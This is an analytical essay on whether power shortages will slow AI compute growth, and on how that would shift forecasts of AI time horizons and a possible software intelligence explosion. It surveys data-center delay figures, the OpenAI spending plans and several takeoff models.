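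| Grid connection with cuts at peaks | Shorter than for guaranteed supply | Same batteries, or some lost computing | 76 GW in the Duke estimate | Local lines, lack of experience |
| Training at many sites | Depends on each site's power | Under 1% of construction cost for the network | 10 GW for one run | Connections, permits, complexity |

### Waiting times and late projects in 2026

The US has perhaps 30 to 40 GW of AI capacity today, so reaching 100 GW by 2030 would take another 60 to 70 GW. If on-site gas supplied 15 to 27 GW of that, solar sites and the grid would have to provide the remaining 33 to 55 GW.

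Money has less influence on the grid than on turbine makers. Most US grid operators handle connection requests in the order they arrive, so a rich applicant can't simply pay to go first. The median wait for a new power plant rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute DRI, reports that transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months. High prices have not quickly fixed the shortages either. Electricity suppliers in PJM's area paid $14.7 billion in a 2025 auction for future capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier, but PJM still couldn't buy as much that year as it expected to need.

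Many data centers are late. In February, the research firm Sightline Climate warned that 30 to 50 percent of the projects due in 2026 could be delayed. According to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), up to 11 GW of planned capacity showed no sign of construction, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports the same percentages from a company called Currence in July, along with the same 11 GW and the same count of 777 projects. These figures look like one dataset published twice, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

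In October, the Financial Times published a count by RegLayer, a company that tracks regulation. According to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) on the South Korean site iNews24, the count covered at least 47 large US data center projects that were late, withdrawn or refused approval during the year. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) describes the 47 projects as having fallen through, which is too strong because a late project may still open. Sightline had found only nine cancellations, according to Latitude Media.

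The insurance broker Howden most directly challenges the idea that companies can avoid the grid. Data centers used about 5 percent of US grid capacity in 2025. Arshad reports Howden's estimate that they would have to get up to 58 percent of their power, about 110 GW, from elsewhere to stay at that share through 2030. Howden thinks this is unlikely, and the IEA's figure of 15 to 27 GW for on-site gas suggests that it is right. But data centers don't have to stay at 5 percent. Howden's figures imply total demand of about 190 GW. If on-site gas supplied 27 GW, the remaining 163 GW would be about 10 percent of grid capacity. That would be difficult and politically unpopular but physically achievable, especially if data centers cut their use at peak hours.

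### Delays with other causes

Only some of these delays are evidence of an electricity bottleneck, since Jeong's examples have a mix of causes. Oracle warned its partners in September that power for a site in New Mexico might come late, but it did not change the site's opening date. Some sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and SoftBank, have had trouble with both power and permits. A $45 billion deal between Anthropic and the British company Nscale is uncertain partly because Nscale may not raise the money for its West Virginia data center.

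Finance became a much larger problem during the autumn. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September (Parekh, 2026, *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*). Local opposition delayed or stopped $130 billion of projects in the first quarter (TechRadar, *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*). In November, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Builders also lack skilled workers. No source shows how much of the delayed capacity is due to each cause, and several causes can affect the same project. For example, a lender may refuse a loan because the power is uncertain.

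Tight credit poses a different problem for Ho and colleagues, who wrote that the most important question is whether people will keep spending on AI. A company that can't borrow can't pay extra for fast power, even if power is a small part of its costs. Some companies with plenty of money have also chosen not to pay extra for it. An analysis reported by Fortune (2026) in March found that growth in spending by the largest developers was slowing, partly because Google and Meta preferred the grid to building their own power plants. Oracle, by contrast, borrowed to build on-site gas power.

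### Which kind of shortage the evidence fits

So far, the evidence fits a delay better than slower growth or a ceiling. Both the largest sites and worldwide AI capacity kept growing quickly in 2026. Stargate's Abilene site had 0.3 GW running in April, according to Epoch AI, and that figure has since more than doubled.

Capacity can grow fast even when a large share of projects finish late. Suppose developers plan to add twice as much capacity each year as the year before, and 40 percent of it always arrives a year late. Each year they complete 60 percent of the current plan and 40 percent of the previous one, which was half the size, for a total equal to 80 percent of the current plan. Capacity keeps doubling and stays about four months behind schedule, or about six months if the late projects take two extra years. This is close to what Ho and colleagues predicted.

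Growth would slow if the share of projects running late kept rising or if delays kept getting longer. There's no clear sign that the share is rising. In 2025, 26 percent of projects were late and developers quietly moved the dates of another 10 percent, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). The total of 36 percent is within the range Sightline forecast for 2026. Still, slower growth from around 2028 is a serious possibility. By then companies will have used the easiest sites and the rental turbines, and much of what they need will depend on transformers and transmission lines that take four years or more.

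Ho and colleagues would be wrong if the total power added for AI each year, across all companies and regions, fell close to zero and stayed there for two years while developers with money and chips in hand couldn't get power sooner at any price. Chip prices would help rule out other causes. When power is the limit, chips already running should rent for more, while chips waiting in warehouses lose value. A memory shortage would instead leave data centers with power but too few chips, and a shortage of finance would leave sellers of both power and chips looking for buyers.

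## The view that slower hardware growth would delay transformative AI by years

Even if money can overcome most power shortages, growth in AI compute might still slow, for lack of electricity or for another reason. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated the resulting delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025). They argue that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would slow in proportion to growth in compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of task length.

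### How the model ties ability to computing

Whitfill and his colleagues measure ability by time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, and in the model, the growth in compute explains the growth in the horizon.

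It starts from the assumption that time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F is a function left unspecified for now.

Algorithms improve through experiments, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

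E is experiment compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E stopped growing, every discovery would raise the bottom of the fraction while the top stayed the same, and progress would gradually slow toward zero. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. In the long run, A therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E, with both rates measured in doublings per year.

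If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a company's research compute, everything that drives the time horizon grows in step with that total:

growth of time horizon = constant × growth of research compute

The constant comes from OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate. Because both trends were steady, F has to be a power law, meaning each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor.

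The equation for algorithmic progress has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding human staff, which had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year at OpenAI. If staff kept growing while compute growth halved, growth in time horizon would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

The number of AI researchers could grow much faster than a human staff. Some forecasters therefore expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. The model can't produce one because it assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. Its forecasts explicitly apply only until such an explosion begins, so they provide no evidence that one won't happen.

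### A check on two families of models

The power law is the easiest part of the argument to test. Developers often release one model in several sizes, trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. A is constant within such a family, so a plot of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on log-log axes. Families with different algorithms should have lines of the same slope.

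Whitfill and his colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They mostly estimated time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. When they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points. Ten times as much compute was associated with a time horizon nearly three times as long.

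The lines flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent but did not fully remove the flattening. Two families of models from 2024 can't show that the relationship will hold for systems that work for weeks at a time, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive.

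The same slope implies that algorithms have been improving by a factor of about 3.5 a year. That estimate is close to others, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

### The forecast

To get dates from the model, Whitfill and his colleagues took OpenAI's projection of its computing costs up to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the final year's rate. On this path, compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown moves the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

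More demanding milestones have longer delays because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed. In METR's original data, the time horizon at 80 percent reliability was about five times shorter than at 50 percent. Closing that gap takes 16 months at one doubling every seven months, and longer once the doublings slow down. Transformative AI probably requires high reliability on long tasks, so this pattern is the best reason to expect a delay of years. When the forecasters included the bend in the lines, the projected delay for tasks lasting one week grew from two years to seven.

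However, time horizon is only a rough guide to transformative AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks used to measure it are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and AI does worse on messier work. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's full day of work.

Time horizons also seem to have grown faster than the old trend since the forecast came out. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the new model was presumably near or above that limit. Getting from GPT-5's level to 16 hours should have taken about 20 months on the old trend, but apparently took nine. The comparison is imprecise because the models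 come from two companies and the second measurement is at the edge of METR's range. If the comparison is right, either research compute grew unusually fast or ability no longer rises in strict proportion to it.

### OpenAI's plan and its spending in 2026

The slowdown in this forecast comes from OpenAI's budget and has nothing to do with power. The company's plan, which The Information reported in September 2025, was to spend $350 billion on server rentals through 2030, and it was already preparing to add $100 billion (Gill, 2025, *OpenAI Plans Additional $100 Billion In Server Spending To Ease Compute Crunch*).

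The plan has since grown a great deal. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion in February 2026 and that a company presentation in July contained a figure of $856 billion. Stan cautions that the July figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and may include more than the February figure. Quartz (2026) gave a total of about $750 billion, also in July.

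Actual spending has risen quickly too. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that it expected to spend $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026). That one year's spending would be a seventh of the original $350 billion. In November, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) put OpenAI's growth at threefold a year.

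This doesn't contradict the forecast, in which growth slows only from about 2028. The larger budgets still imply a slowdown. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and $856 billion from 2026 to 2030, its spending has to grow an average of only 1.65 times a year after 2026. Growth in the training budget, which is closer to the input the model uses, slows more sharply. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* describes an early-2026 plan to spend $32 billion on training that year, around $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, training costs double in 2027 and then grow about 1.3 times a year.

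The bigger budget would still bring the forecast dates forward. July's total is about 2.4 times the original plan. If OpenAI's compute in 2030 is larger by the same factor, the model gives a time horizon about 2.4 times as long, equal to nine months of progress at the old pace or a year and a half at half that pace. The four-year delay for month-long tasks would shrink to roughly three years. But a budget that can more than double within a year is a poor guide to computing in 2030, and a physical limit such as power would be harder to change.

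### Why larger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho expect compute scaling to slow regardless of OpenAI's spending plans. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), they argue that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a new AI model and releasing it.

On this view, investors prefer to expand compute in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, because a thousandfold increase would cost at least a thousand times as much and nobody knows how much it would earn. They want to see what each stage earns before they pay for the next. If larger stages take longer, investors also wait longer for each result, and growth slows.

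| Investment by one company | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

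Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, it would get there around 2035. The delay is longer than the added lead time of any one stage because the waits add up.

Electricity is only one of the constraints in the table. The estimate for power plants is also optimistic, since large US plants have historically taken two to six years to build and Edelman and Ho assume that demand from AI will keep construction times near the low end. A company that needs a large grid connection can wait as long for power as it takes to build a new chip factory.

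The size of the effect is a matter of judgment. Edelman and Ho put it at about a year per tenfold increase, but in their caveats they use eight months as the standard figure and consider four months plausible. They also mention that xAI built Colossus far faster than usual, that a government could pay to speed up construction, and that investors might not need to wait for revenue if better tests could predict it. Even if they are right about total compute, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because companies can move compute from other uses into training.

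The leading companies have not slowed down so far. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) cites Anthropic's expansion to argue that finance is unlikely to stop frontier companies in the near term, although the fall in AI borrowing during the autumn makes this less certain.

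Industry-wide data give their argument more support. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between generations of Nvidia chips.

The leading companies' compute has grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Within five years they have about 80 percent. To keep quadrupling after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year,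 starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop if compute growth slows, since chips would still improve and companies could train new models on the compute they had.

### A worked example: four years of progress with frozen power

Electricity can cause the same slowdown, and a simple calculation shows how long the delay might be. It is illustrative and uses round numbers.

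Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, ranging from about 3 to 4 times a year. Suppose that compute has been growing 3.3 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year. Effective compute then grows 3.3 × 3 = 9.9 times a year, or about tenfold.

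Now power stops growing, and compute grows only 1.4 times a year as newer chips replace old ones. The new pace of progress, as a share of the old one, is

(log 1.4 + log a) / (log 3.3 + log 3)

where a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year after the freeze. Logarithms are the right measure because each tenfold increase in effective compute counts as the same amount of progress. The result depends heavily on a.

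| Algorithms after the freeze | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Pace | Time for four years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No freeze) | 3× | 9.9× | 100% | 4 years |
| Improve as before | 3× | 4.2× | 63% | 6.4 years |
| Slow in proportion to compute | 1.36× | 1.9× | 28% | 14 years |
| Improve at double the log rate, thanks to AI | 9× | 12.6× | 111% | 3.6 years |

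If algorithms keep improving as before, a complete freeze on new power delays transformative AI by about two and a half years. The delay is this short because algorithms provided almost half of the earlier progress and chips continue to improve.

If algorithms slow in proportion to compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the freeze causes a ten-year delay, with the time horizon doubling every 25 months instead of every seven. In their version with human staff, progress would be slightly faster, at about 35 percent of its pace without a freeze, as long as the staff kept growing. Four years of progress would then take about 11. Both estimates probably overstate the delay at first, because algorithmic progress in the model takes time to fall to its long-run rate after compute growth slows.

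The table's last row assumes that AI does so much research that algorithms improve as much in six months as they used to in a year. Progress is then slightly faster than before the freeze, so there is no delay relative to the old trend. But AI could presumably speed up research without a freeze too. Effective compute would then grow almost 30 times a year, and four years of progress at the old rate would take 2.7 years rather than the 3.6 it would take with the freeze. The freeze would therefore still delay progress by almost a year.

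The length of the delay depends more on whether algorithmic progress slows than on the starting assumptions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that global compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. If prior growth is set at 2.6 times a year instead of 3.3, four years of progress would take 5.7 years if algorithms kept improving as before, and about 11 if their progress slowed in proportion to compute growth. The aging of a company's chips would lengthen the delay. If it lowered growth under the freeze from 1.4 to 1.3 times a year, and prior growth were 3.3 times a year, the same two cases would take 6.7 and 18 years.

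People disagree about whether a power ceiling would slow algorithmic progress in proportion to compute or whether AI would speed that progress up. In Whitfill and his colleagues' main equation, a company with a million AI researchers would find better algorithms no faster than a company with a thousand if both could run the same experiments. People who expect AI to speed up research think that enough good researchers could make up for much of the missing compute by choosing better experiments and learning more from small ones. An unchanged rate of 3 times a year falls between these views, but the help from AI would have to offset the loss of experiments almost exactly, which would be a coincidence.

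## The view that AI research could speed up without more hardware

Some forecasters think AI could speed up AI research even if no company could add another chip. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI did all the work of AI researchers while the stock of hardware stayed the same. Better software would let a company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the chips it already had, and those researchers would improve the software further. If this loop were strong enough, progress would keep accelerating without any new power. Whitfill and colleagues left this possibility, called a software intelligence explosion, out of their forecast.

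The loop could start with a very large AI workforce, because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's compute could now support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, if expert-level AI took as much compute to run as today's models. But the first AI systems to match experts may need much more. If they had to run for thousands of seconds to do one second's worth of a human expert's work, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

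AI companies have automated only part of this work so far. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They also cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

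Eth and Davidson explain the condition for acceleration with a simplified example in which research consists of writing papers. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and progress is accelerating. The workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates if the work needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows if it grows by more.

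Eth and Davidson measure this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done in the field so far) doubles. Software "doubles" when it improves enough to help research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

The effect of r on fixed hardware follows in three steps. One doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Because the total grows by that factor every time, so does the amount of new research in each round. But twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, which halves the time:

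time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, and progress slows. The table shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) if the first doubling took a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
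|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | under 3 months |

Even in the fading case, software improves a thousandfold in about two years. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an r of 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined. A company whose power supply stopped growing just as AI took over its research might therefore not notice a slowdown for a year.

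### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet observe r for a workforce of AI researchers, so analysts estimate it from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data are from Epoch AI's study of image recognition, where the efficiency of training doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

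Davidson and his colleague Houlden started from the same 1.4 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), then adjusted it for differences between past research on image recognition and future research by AI on fixed hardware. Forethought, the research organization that published Eth and Davidson's paper, also published this one.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
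| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
| The easier improvements are gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Two of these steps follow from fixed hardware, and together they reduce r from 4 to 1.7. Without them, the final step would leave r at about 2.8, well above the threshold for accelerating progress. By this estimate, fixed hardware removes most of r's margin above that threshold.

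Every step involves a lot of judgment. The first adjustment doubles r based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 is based on an OpenAI estimate that, when researchers held ability fixed, image recognition became twice as efficient every 16 months rather than every nine. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final value. Eth and Davidson's adjustments gave a range of 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, and they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 percent.

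Newer estimates look more favorable before they are adjusted for fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. But these values also come from a period in which compute was growing. Davidson and Houlden's two reductions for fixed hardware would lower them to between 0.5 and 0.8, although some of their upward adjustments might apply as well.

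### A simulation with no new compute

Davidson and Houlden use their estimate of r to simulate AI progress after AI has taken over AI research. They hold compute constant throughout, so theirs is the most direct model available of a hard power ceiling. They estimate a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of progress at recent rates would fit into a single year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would. For comparison, OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

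The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden assume that this makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They drew on surveys of AI researchers for this range and chose cautious values. They also assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches physical limits, and that r falls steadily to zero on the way there.

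Most of the first result, three years of progress in one, comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress at the old rate. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so this would equal four years of overall progress. The loop could therefore still produce three years of progress if the pace fell somewhat. Ten years in one would require an unusually large initial speed-up or sustained acceleration, with software still far from its limits.

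The acceleration in this model is also much gentler than in the simple formula, which assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Davidson and Houlden expect researchers who work in parallel to duplicate some of each other's work. They also give labor and experiments equal weight in producing better software. Together, these assumptions multiply the exponent in the formula by about 0.3. With an r of 1.2, each doubling then takes 97 percent as long as the previous one, rather than 89 percent. Other researchers doubt that labor can replace experiments even this much.

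A real power ceiling would differ from the simulation in two ways. First, operators could still replace old chips with more efficient ones, so compute would keep growing slowly. Second, in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, compute stops growing only once AI has taken over research. If the ceiling came several years earlier, the company would start the simulation with fewer chips and therefore fewer AI researchers.

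### More researchers or better ones

Forethought's models convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra AI workers. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project consider this an unnatural way to measure progress. In their model, the feedback loop depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company with a fixed power supply can run only a limited number of experiments, so it gains more from choosing better ones than from adding staff to write code.

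*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in AI's research taste make research accelerate without extra compute or better coding. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI's taste improves, how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a typical researcher does, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. It doesn't happen with Lifland's median settings, because each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings get faster. The full model also includes growing compute and better coding, which make takeoff faster than taste alone would. A power ceiling would remove most of the speed-up from growing compute.

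Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also objects to the assumption that research depends only on the total amount of labor. If it did, a large enough group of first-year computer science students could match the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

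With compute and human staff fixed, research accelerates indefinitely only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that humans do. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates r separately for each, at 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

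An explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency has been improving. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth ends in an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do. For a company short of power, the rate of efficiency growth is the most important number, because it determines how many AI researchers the company can run on the chips it has. But Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for training or experiments could still prevent an explosion where the model predicts one.

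The four estimates of the odds of acceleration on fixed compute are similar: 30 to 60 percent for Eth and Davidson, about 60 percent for Davidson and Houlden, 38 percent for the AI Futures Project and 49 percent for Tadepalli. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Davidson worked on two of them and Tadepalli relies on some of the same measurements of algorithmic progress.

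### Time to train new models

Some improvements reach the AI researchers only after the company trains a new model, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. If every generation needed a run that long, progress could not keep accelerating no matter how good the researchers were.

Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its next run. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90 percent as long as the one before, even an unlimited number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months at 75 percent. Shortening the runs would mean smaller improvements per generation. Davidson estimated that training could make the period between full automation and superhuman AI up to three times as long. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, for example by giving it better tools.

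Forecasters disagree about how much training time matters. When Davidson and Houlden required training runs to get shorter as progress accelerated, their results hardly changed, partly because they had already allowed for training time in the initial speed-up. The AI Futures forecasters found a larger effect in summer 2026, when they added the time a company needs to train an AI with its new algorithms, which they had previously left out. This made their predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

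A power ceiling would make this problem worse. A company with plenty of electricity can finish a training run sooner by using more chips. Under a ceiling, the company would have to take those chips from experiments or from its AI researchers, or wait for better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

### Which feedback loops a ceiling would block

AI could also speed up its own development by improving hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes separate feedback loops for software, chip technology and chip production. In the chip technology loop, AI does the kind of research done by companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, which leads to better chips and so to better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and make more chips.

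| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth | Under a power ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train new models | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude | Continues |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make new chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude | Continues only through operations per joule |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude on Earth | Blocked, except to replace old chips |

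The last column is an inference from the identity between power and compute. A ceiling on energy for AI wouldn't stop the software loop, since better algorithms need no additional electricity once a company has found them. It would stop the chip production loop almost entirely, because chips are useless without power to run them. Davidson and colleagues derive the room for growth in chip production from the amount of energy that people could capture on Earth, and a ceiling would remove that room.

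A power ceiling would block some of the gains from better chip technology but not others. A chip that does twice as many operations per joule doubles what a site can compute, but one that is merely cheaper or faster doesn't help if it uses proportionally more power. This weakens the case for acceleration in the second loop. The 65 percent estimate rests largely on historical data in which each doubling of hardware research led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. Under a power ceiling, computing per joule matters instead, and it has doubled only about every two years. AI might speed that up considerably. Davidson and colleagues estimate that current kinds of chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude. The other four orders of magnitude would require technology close to a basic physical limit on the energy that ordinary computation needs.

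On these estimates, a ceiling would leave about 18 of the 23 orders of magnitude within reach, so it would mainly affect how AI reached its eventual capabilities rather than set a low limit on them. Improved chips would also arrive slowly, because manufacturers need roughly a year to make as many chips as are already in use.

### A later takeoff that depends more on software

If a lack of electricity limited compute before AI could do AI research, takeoff would start later and with fewer easy algorithmic improvements left to find. Developers would already have used more of them to reach the same level of ability with less compute.

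Davidson and Houlden's assumptions allow a rough estimate of this effect. A company whose power stopped growing in 2027 would have six to eight times less compute in mid-2030 than on METR's path. Software would have to improve by almost one extra order of magnitude to compensate. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by about 0.17 for each order of magnitude, so it would drop from 1.2 to about 1.05 by the time AI took over research, still just above the threshold. This change is small compared with the uncertainty about r. Eth and Davidson similarly write that an explosion is more likely the sooner AI automates research.

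Once takeoff began, the ceiling's effect would depend on r. If r were well above 1, software could improve enormously within a year or two, before new power plants would have made much difference anyway. In that case, the ceiling would have given people more time to prepare before takeoff but little extra time during it.

If r were below 1, or soon fell below it, the power ceiling would matter much more. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider plausible, a software explosion slows after raising effective compute by about three orders of magnitude, which they equate with one jump in ability like that from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Further progress then depends on hardware. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, compute alone would deliver another such jump in about six years. Under a power ceiling, with chip efficiency improving 1.4 times a year, it would take about 20 years, unless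 AI made chip efficiency improve much faster.

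## Does finding better algorithms require more computing?

In the earlier example, a freeze on power caused a delay of about two and a half years if algorithms kept improving as before, and about ten years if their improvement slowed in proportion to compute. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on whether more and better researchers can make up for a lack of experiments.

### How the standard formula limits research speed

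Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either one eventually holds everything back. Tom Davidson applies the usual formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

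research speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute and L is research labor, each set to 1 at today's level. The halves give the two inputs equal weight. The elasticity σ determines ρ through σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and ρ is negative when the inputs are complements.

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows. With unlimited labor, only the compute term would remain, so research speed can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ) while K stays at 1. This limit is twice today's speed at an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) and 32 times today's speed at an elasticity of 0.83 (ρ = −0.2).

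| Elasticity | Speed with 10 times the labor | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

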